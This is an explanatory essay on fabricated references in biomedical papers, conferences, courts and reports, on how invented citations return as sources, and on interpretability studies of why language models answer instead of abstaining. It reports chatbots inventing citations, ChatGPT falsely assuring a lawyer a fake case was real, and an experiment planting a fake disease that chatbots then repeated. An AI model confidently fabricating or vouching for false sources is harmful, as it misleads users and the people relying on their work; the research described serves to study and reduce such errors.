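Topaz's team published its audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered nearly 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles. The share of articles with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

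Both audits found the same trend, but Zhao's total for one year is 36 times Topaz's total for three. Zhao and colleagues also counted preprints, but the gap is nearly as large for PubMed Central alone. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 articles. At the average of about 66,000 articles a month, that is about 340 fabricated references a month, compared with Zhao's 8,140 for August.

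Most of the difference probably comes from how the references were selected. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), Topaz's team checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number of an article's record in the main index of medical research. A program looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. This method is good at finding mismatches, but an article that does not exist has no number, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number or an invented one.

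The team left out about 23 per cent of the references because they had no identifier, and one would expect most fabricated references to be among them. The excluded references come to about 760,000 a month, so they could include Zhao's 8,140, which would be roughly 1 per cent of them.

The audits also had different standards of proof. Topaz's team classified individual references, and estimated that 91 per cent of those it called fabricated really were. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught. The figures of 4,046 references and one article in 277 are therefore best read as minimums. Zhao's figure is an estimate of the total, and depends on the assumption that nothing else raised the number of untraceable titles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says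 analysis* (2026) attributes to *Nature* a third estimate, much closer to Zhao's, that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI.

Unlike Zhao's method, the *Lancet* audit can provide actual examples. In one 2025 article about surgical methods of diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked did not exist. All 18 suited the article's narrow subject and credited real urologists. The audit also found signs of paper mills, such as two authors who shared 11 papers in a single surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references in total. But 2,564 of the 2,810 affected articles had only one or two fabricated references, which again looks more like carelessness than fraud. Review articles, which doctors often read in place of the original studies, had a rate of fabrication 57 per cent higher than other articles.

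Few of these references are likely to disappear soon. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected articles when the team did its audit. In the same article, Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the nonexistent works, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

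### Counts from computing conferences

Computer scientists have checked their own conferences, where AI use is heavy. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL and two related language-processing conferences. They found 20 papers with a hallucinated reference in 2024 (0.28 per cent) and 275 in 2025 (2.59 per cent). They used a broader definition than the two audits, also counting references to real papers with at least two important details wrong. One hallucinated reference credited "Y. Zhang and Others" and had an identifier ending in 12345. Another analysis covered 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Rao and Callison-Burch report that 66 per cent of those citations were total fabrications.

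A smaller study, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), offers the clearest comparison with the time before chatbots. It used the same procedure to check citations at four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. It found no nonexistent or reworded titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for citations. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 hallucinated references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

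Automatic counts are unreliable without a manual check. Programs that read reference lists from PDF files often garble them, and a garbled title looks just like an invented one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that 17.0 per cent of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved, after a re-audit traced much of the problem to such errors. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but their manual check found hallucinated references in only 295 of them.

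### Courts, governments and consultants

In the best-known legal case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the plaintiff's two lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had said yes. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal analyst, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. By May 2026 it had 1,459 entries, according to Bove. New cases had risen from two or three a month when Charlotin began, about a year earlier, to about five a day. Some of the increase must reflect greater vigilance, because a case enters the database only if a judge or an opponent notices the problem, and after *Mata* they knew what to look for. The count also can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-generated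 text and no errors.

A tracker like this can include cases in which nobody established that the lawyer used AI. A judge may infer it because the cited decisions do not exist. That inference is often reasonable, but the lawyer may deny using AI or say nothing.

It can be hard to establish where a false source came from. The Education Accord of Newfoundland and Labrador, a plan for the Canadian province's schools and universities, called for the ethical use of AI and cited more than 15 sources that do not exist. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* reports that one of them matches an example in a University of Victoria style guide. The guide teaches students how to format references and carries a warning on its first page that many of its citations are fictitious. A chatbot may have reproduced the example from its training text or from a web search, but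 a person could also have copied it from the guide.

In other cases, the people responsible have acknowledged using AI. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm repaid part of its fee for a government report after an academic found references to nonexistent works. The firm disclosed in the corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model. Steven Rosenbaum acknowledged using AI tools in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality in which *The New York Times* found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations.

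### How an invention comes back as a source

Once a fabricated reference is published, other people and programs can find it and use it. Suppose a chatbot supplies "Winter diet of the grey wagtail on upland streams", the invented title from the earlier example, and a hurried ornithologist cites it in a conference paper. The publisher then posts the paper online with its reference list.

Google Scholar reads such lists to count citations. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry anyway. The entry is marked "CITATION" and has a title, authors and a citation count, but no text. This gives authors credit for citations to real works that exist only in print, but the invented wagtail article can get the same kind of entry.

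A second ornithologist finds the entry, can't open the article, assumes it is behind a paywall and cites it. The article's citation count goes up, which makes it look more respectable. Reference software and library catalogues may copy the details, and a library may offer to order the article. When someone later asks a chatbot with web search whether the article exists, the search returns the papers that cite it.

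Tay saw this last step happen with a real example. In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, received a manuscript that cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". He works on all three subjects in the title and had published in the journal named in the citation. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching for the title and finding a second version in another paper, with a different year and journal and with Nelli Piattoeva, a real former co-author, added as second author.

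By the time Tay looked, Google Scholar listed 43 citations to the nonexistent article. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find it. ChatGPT confidently replied that the article existed, but the source it gave was a page from another journal that had only cited the article. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes found a social media post exposing the article as fake and answered correctly, but it reached other conclusions when the question was worded differently.

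Some of the 43 authors who cited the invented article may have got it directly from a chatbot rather than copied it from another paper. Requests for literature on data in schools trigger the same associations in the model, and these lead to Williamson, Piattoeva and the same few words. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this reference. The study describes such inventions as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. It also examined ten AI-written essays on the subject, and one of their references exactly matched the most common version of the invented article. The two versions that Williamson found have different journals, years and page numbers, which suggests that chatbots invented them separately. Identical page numbers in two papers would point to copying,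 though not conclusively.

The nonexistent article may not have originated with a chatbot, since some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay thinks a person may have merged two real works by mistake, but adds that these papers come from such poor outlets that their dates may be wrong.

Invented references that return as sources make it harder to blame a particular author. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two later papers cite. Their authors could have copied the entry in good faith without using a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that a hallucinated reference alone should not lead to an immediate penalty. Such a reference does show that the author had not read the cited work.

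Bienz and colleagues found that the title of one nonexistent article in their collection did turn up on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. The text was unfinished, with empty figures and bullet points in place of paragraphs. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same account later added about 40 similar papers. Somebody may have produced the paper to fit the reference, though the timing could also mean that the citing authors had just found it there.

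### The bears again, and a planted disease

Smith's second conversation about the Russian bears, this time with Microsoft's Copilot, shows that corrections can also become sources for the inventions they correct. Copilot repeated ChatGPT's answer almost word for word, including the count of 49 and the order of the names, and added that these "brave bears" had served in the 1960s. ChatGPT's numbers had changed from chat to chat, so Copilot is very unlikely to have produced the same answer by chance.

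Copilot cited three articles about ChatGPT's mistake and one about Soviet space dogs. According to Mind Matters, two of the three articles quoted Smith or were by him, but neither was the one in which he had reported the answer with 49 bears. Copilot must have got the text from a page it did not cite or from the model's training, so its list of sources doesn't show how the error came back.

A search would favour the error because hardly anyone had written a page stating that no bears have been to space, since nobody had thought otherwise. An article that criticises ChatGPT's answer usually quotes both the question and the answer, so it matches the query better than any history of space travel. The model should then take into account that the article quotes the answer to reject it, but Copilot did not.

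Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether chatbots would pick up a planted falsehood. Her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at computer screens, and posted fake papers about it online. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that ChatGPT might then suggest bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) also lists Gemini and Copilot.

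According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India also mistook the fake papers for genuine ones and cited them in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which later retracted their article.

The bixonimania case is clearer evidence than the bears because the team knew where the falsehood came from. Nothing had been written about bixonimania before the fake papers appeared, so the chatbots must have got it from those papers or from something that repeated them. But the test covers only how chatbots pick up published falsehoods, not how invented references get published. The team also wrote whole articles with symptoms and causes, which give a search engine much more to find than a single title in a reference list. The published accounts don't include how often the chatbots suggested the disease.

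Invented references could also recirculate through training. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers train models on open collections that now contain hallucinated references, so future models may learn them. Tay doubts that this matters much for any one reference, because it would be a tiny fraction of the training text. Niimi's results partly support this doubt, since GPT-4.1's accuracy reached its midpoint only at about 90 citations, roughly twice the 43 that Tay saw for Williamson's nonexistent article. A model might still learn an invented reference that far more papers cite. For now, there is much better evidence for recirculation through search than through training.

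Copying also makes an invented reference more likely to be left out of the counts. In the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues say they accepted a title that they could find only in Google Scholar if its entry had at least three citations or if at least three records there contained the title. "Education governance and datafication", with 43 citations, would count as real. Their estimate therefore probably leaves out some of the most widely copied inventions.

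Many real books and reports also appear in Google Scholar only as citations, and a stricter rule would have counted them as hallucinations, so the group chose to risk an undercount. It also found that references to nonexistent publications that already had citations in Google Scholar have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. With other thresholds, the estimates followed much the same trend over time.

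## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing

The association account explains what a chatbot's invention contains, but not why the chatbot answered instead of writing "I don't know". The model's internal activity may be the same for questions it can answer and questions it can't, or it may differ without affecting the answer. Researchers can test these possibilities by recording and changing that activity.

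### Recording and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token and passes these lists to the next layer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers, each of which produces 2,048 numbers per token. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

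A *linear probe* is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers record the activations for many questions, label each question (for example, by whether the model answered it correctly), and choose the weights so that one group gets high totals and the other low ones. If the formula also works on new questions, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a random question from the group meant to score high gets a higher total than a random question from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

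A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns, without labeled examples, to rewrite the model's internal list of numbers as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. One for Qwen3-1.7B uses 50 of its 32,768 features at a time. Researchers name a feature after reading the texts that activate it, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation of a pattern.

A probe or a feature may reflect a pattern that the model never uses. Researchers test for this with an *intervention*, in which they strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model is running and see whether the answer changes.

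### A familiar name without the facts

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used all of these tools except the probe on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively for one of the two groups, and the best of them showed this pattern for all four kinds of entity. The "unknown" feature was active for a film called *20 Angry Men*, a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and a player called Michael Joordan.

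The group then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on average, but it could make the model invent an answer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer with this feature strengthened.

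The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before post-training. Pretraining had therefore already produced a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and post-training apparently connected this distinction to refusal.

Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

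The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so declining is the default for any question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. But when the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When they artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

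This mechanism can fail if a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a corrupted reference, naming "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by three other people. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own group, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

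For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. For Karpathy, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features, so Haiku started to answer. The association account can explain why it named that paper, because both Karpathy and the paper are closely associated with deep learning. The researchers confirmed the role of the "known answer" features by changing their activity. Activating them made Haiku invent a paper for Batson, and weakening them enough for Karpathy made it decline.

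Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the failure as recognising a name without knowing anything else about the person. That doesn't quite fit the example, since the paper Haiku named suggests that the model had a good deal of information about Karpathy, possibly including the titles of his real papers. One of those titles also contains "ImageNet", which would make a mix-up easy. The experiment shows that the familiar name led Haiku to answer, but not that it lacked the right answer.

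The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and some failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

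If ChatGPT had a similar mechanism in 2023, it would help to explain Henrietta, because Gary Marcus's name was familiar and his pets were not. It would not explain the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen as easily, because his name should have been as unfamiliar as Batkin's and ChatGPT should have declined by default. Nobody has published a similar analysis of those versions of ChatGPT, so neither case can confirm the account.

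Haiku can also decline a question that it is able to answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Haiku was told to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It answered "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks, although it gave the correct answer without the instruction. The role had strengthened the same kind of "I don't know" activity that an unfamiliar name does.

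### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Some questions have no available answer, however familiar their subject is. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly models lean towards answering them. Before a model picks its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The group listed tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and counted all the others as beginning an answer. They defined the margin as

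Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

A model leans towards answering when the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining when it is negative. In one reported case, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question. The best answering token would have that margin if, for example, it scored 20.00 and the best abstaining token scored 16.75. Probabilities grow exponentially with the scores, so the answering token would be about 26 times as probable (e^3.25), and the model would begin to answer.

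The margin is also the sum of contributions from the model's parts, apart from a small constant term. Suppose the earlier layers contribute +8 and the last layers −4.75, so the total is again +3.25. The last layers push towards abstaining, but their contribution would have to be below −8 to change the outcome.

The group tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. One set had questions with no definitive answer, another had questions about a passage that might not contain the answer, and the third had questions that required several documents, one of which could be missing. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases, so the first token is a good guide to the whole response.

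The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. The lowest score for any combination of model and question set was 0.640, which is better than guessing. But the margin favoured answering for an average of 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. The models' activity evidently reflected whether a question had an answer, but often not strongly enough to make them abstain.

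To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each one and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the dials towards "on" and, separately, towards "off", and kept the parts whose dials resisted. A median of 5.2 per cent of the parts passed this test, and the researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The parts that promote answering tended to come earlier, while those that promote abstaining had most of their effect in the last fifth of the layers. According to the researchers, models invent answers because the correction towards abstaining comes late and is too weak.

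That describes only half of the errors. On the questions held back for testing, the same models also leaned towards abstaining on 32.0 per cent of the *answerable* questions. Amplifying either group of parts by a moderate amount, up to three times, reduced one error and increased the other:

| | Leaned towards answering an unanswerable question | Leaned towards abstaining on an answerable one |
|---|---|---|
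| Unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting parts amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

A stronger push towards abstaining would therefore have prevented some invented answers, but also about as many good ones. The models need to better distinguish questions they can answer from those they can't.

Another result suggests that the account of an early push and a late correction is too simple. Removing the answer-promoting parts flipped far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7 per cent) than the other way (3.4 per cent), and made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. If these parts only pushed towards answering, removing them should have made a model abstain more. The result is probably because the dials select parts that favour answering *more* on answerable questions than on unanswerable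 ones, so removing them also removes information about which questions have answers.

The best evidence that the models contain useful information they don't use comes from a small classifier that takes the contributions of the circuit's parts as input. Its choice of whether to answer was correct in 81.4 per cent of cases, compared with 69.2 per cent for the margin alone, and it abstained on only 12.7 per cent of the answerable questions. It had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same question sets, but it also beat the margin on two question sets it hadn't been trained on, for all ten models and for two larger ones.

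The study does not cover wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, so it is little help in explaining responses to requests like the one for a Karpathy paper. It is more relevant to Smith's request for the names of the space bears, which no list of names could have answered correctly.

### A model that answers by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports the opposite default from Anthropic's. The main subject is Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Some concerned well-known facts and some obscure ones that were probably in the training text. Most concerned events that the benchmark dates after the end of the training text:

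| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known (143) | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure (153) | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the training text ended (488) | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined one. Asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man instead of Rod Steiger. When it declined other questions, it nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Almost all of the questions about events after the cutoff mention a year, so a recent date seems to prompt the refusals, rather than a lack of information alone.

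Kazei also searched the dictionary of 32,768 features. One feature was active in every refusal and promoted the word "As", which opens most of them. No comparable feature marked the invented answers. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default. An invented answer would then be an ordinary attempt made without the fact.

The interventions fit this conclusion. Pushing the activations towards refusal, with a push nearly as large as the model's own activity, made 97 per cent of previously wrong answers open with refusal words, but only 30 per cent became actual refusals. The rest typically opened with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect. Pushing in the other direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, while 93 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct. The pattern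 therefore seems to control how a response opens and to have little to do with whether the fact is available.

This qualifies the Commit-Abstain study's use of the first token. A response's opening predicts the rest very well when the model generates it, but not when a researcher forces it.

### Why the defaults might differ

The studies established the default in different ways, so their findings are less directly opposed than they look. Anthropic found features that the chat format activates for any question. Kazei relies on the model's behaviour and on failing to find a feature in a dictionary that captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity. A different dictionary might contain one. The behaviour is harder to dismiss, because the model declined none of 153 obscure questions, and a model that declines by default should have declined at least one.

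Kazei also counts Gemma 2 among the models that decline by default, citing Ferrando's study. That study's clearest result was that an "unknown" feature causes refusal. The same result would also occur in a model that answers by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal.

Size does not explain the difference. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested the much larger Qwen3-14B on questions about real and invented Polish people and places. The model gave 1,600 answers and never declined, though 400 of them were about entities that do not exist. Two Polish models, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B, also never declined, while Gemma-4-12B declined 779 times.

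Linear probes on the activations of all four models nevertheless distinguished real names from invented ones, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Some of that performance may come from how natural the names look, since a classifier given only their spelling reached 0.79. In Gemma, Brzezinka showed that a signal of this kind could control refusals. Shifting the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Shifting them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then made up fluent biographies.

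A model can therefore have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer instead of declining. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among a panel of models asked about people and projects, where some often declined and others always produced a confident biography.

The habit of declining most likely comes from post-training. Haiku named a sport for Batkin when it was continuing a sentence but declined when it was acting as an assistant. In Kazei's tests on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9 per cent of the questions and Qwen declined 1.7 per cent. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. However, Ferrando's group quotes Google's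 report on Gemma 2, according to which the model's training included examples that encourage refusals. That would fit Gemma's intermediate behaviour in Kazei's comparison.

This still compares whole families of models, which differ in their training text and much else. A proper test would post-train two copies of the same base model, teaching only one to decline to answer, and then look for the default in each.

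Whether a model declines also depends on the kind of question, so assuming a single default for each model may be too simple. Gemma-4-12B declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3 per cent of those about cities, which looks more like special caution about biographies than a general response to ignorance. Of the 784 questions in Kazei's main test, Qwen3-1.7B declined only some of those about recent events. In the Commit-Abstain study, a newer Qwen model was the least likely to lean towards answering unanswerable questions.

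### What the internal signals fail to catch

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that using a probe of a model's internal activity to trigger refusals would miss an important group of errors. In their view, the signal the probe detects reflects whether the model is drawing on stored information about the subject, which it can also do when its answer is false.

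The researchers give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model that relies on this association gives the wrong answer when asked where he was born. It has no such association for an obscure person called Brenda Johnston, so an answer like Portland is just a guess. To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as associated with the subject if blocking this flow changed the model's predictions more than it did for an average correct answer.

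On Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods recognised unassociated errors well, with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, so some methods did no better than guessing. The group also trained the model to decline questions that had led to errors and keep its correct answers to the others. It learned to decline 82 per cent of the questions behind unassociated errors but only 33 per cent of those behind associated ones.

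Associated errors also make up a larger share of the wrong answers about famous subjects. The share rose from about 1 per cent for the least popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, to nearly 30 per cent for the most popular third. These are the errors that the association account describes best, and the ones that look most like real recall inside the model. The Karpathy example is probably one of them.

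Probes can also seem more informative than they are, because the wording of a question may be enough to predict the same thing. In Kazei's test, a classifier that saw only the text could tell about 95 per cent of the time whether a question concerned events after the training cutoff. Kazei therefore credits a probe only with what it adds to the best such classifier. By that standard, probes for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly added 3 percentage points or less on these questions, which is within the noise. On PopQA they added about 4 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama 3.2 3B. The evidence that a model's activity predicts its mistakes is therefore strong for some models and weak for others, even at similar sizes.

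### From small models to the largest

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because they are open and cheap to run. Some of the findings also hold in larger models. The Commit-Abstain group repeated its procedure on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where the classifier was on average 6.3 points more accurate than the margin. Another of the models studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was a commercial product whose size Anthropic has not published.

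The largest open model with relevant evidence is Llama 3.3 70B. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had it write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and used Claude with web search to label the ones Claude could not verify. A linear probe on Llama's activations flagged invented items as the model wrote them, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on disagreement between repeated answers. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels in only 84 per cent of 50 cases.

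The same study found that a probe on one model could also detect inventions in text written by another. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the idea that the probe detects a model's awareness that it is guessing, because the probed model had not written the invented citation. Part of the signal may be that the name or title is unfamiliar to any model trained on a large amount of text.

The largest models of 2026 probably also contain such signals, since researchers have found them in every family they examined, from about 1 billion parameters to 70 billion. How those models use the signals is much less certain, partly because only developers can inspect the activations of closed models. The leading models also often reason at length before they answer, and can recall more facts or notice a false premise as they do so. The small-model studies mostly measured activity before the first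 token, and both Kazei and Brzezinka switched off Qwen3's reasoning. A tendency towards answering at that point may mean much less when thousands of tokens of reasoning come before the answer.

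## Why training and testing reward a guess

Post-training can teach a model to decline questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that models need this training because a model that predicts text well will invent facts it has not learned. They also argue that post-training leaves much of this problem in place in many models because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. They prove the claim about prediction as a theorem, but the claim about tests is an argument about incentives with much less measurement behind it.

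### Why a good predictor makes errors

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements, because these can cause false answers. It starts with a set of plausible texts, such as every sentence that gives a date for Kalai's birthday, and divides them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is a sample from a distribution p that contains only valid texts. The model's own distribution, p̂, gives the probability that it would write each text. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

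The next step is to use the model as a classifier, a program that sorts texts into valid and invalid. Half of the texts it has to sort come from p, and the other half are random errors. The classifier accepts a text if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is it valid?". The theorem is

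err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The term |V| ÷ |E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with questions about birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If the texts the classifier accepts make up 70 per cent of real text but 80 per cent of what the model writes, δ is 0.1. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down.

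The proof covers two cases, errors that the classifier accepts and valid texts that it rejects. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30 per cent of real text. A calibrated model must also write rejected texts about 30 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these outputs are errors, because the rejected valid texts are few and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. Valid texts are half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 15 per cent, and the model's is again about twice that.

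We can check this on a model that has no information about somebody's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Not counting "I don't know", there are 364 possible errors. Since 1/365 is just below 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that the model's error rate is at least 363/364. The actual rate is 364/365, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

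The theorem is useful because researchers already understand which things are hard to classify. A model can learn to avoid misspellings because spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that labels photos of pets. It can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos will teach it to work out a new pet's birthday.

A model can also be too simple to capture a pattern that does exist. Older language models predicted each word from only the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "She" and "He" are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

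### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found a way to estimate some of these errors from the training text. They used a statistical method, dating back to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net are each the only one of their species in the net, about a fifth of future catches will belong to species the collector hasn't seen.

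Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. These 200 are singleton facts, so the singleton rate is 20 per cent. About 20 per cent of further birthday statements would then concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. If users ask about birthdays in the same proportions, a base model has to guess at about 20 per cent of the answers, and nearly all of those guesses will be wrong. The model may have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, which are used here only to estimate how many others are missing.

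The version in the preprint by Kalai and colleagues also allows for questions and abstentions. With a singleton rate s and N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent that

err ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the 20 per cent above is only an estimate. For 100 million examples the term shrinks to about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20 per cent must then be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time.

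Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. In the proof, a calibrated model abstains as often as its training text does. That rate depends on how often the writers didn't know the answer, and has little to do with what the model has failed to learn.

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem involves no prompts, so the result also does not depend on false presuppositions, such as the one in their example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named".

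Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by training very simple models on facts about films and varying the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100 per cent, but these models became less calibrated as singletons increased, so the lower figure is consistent with the theorem.

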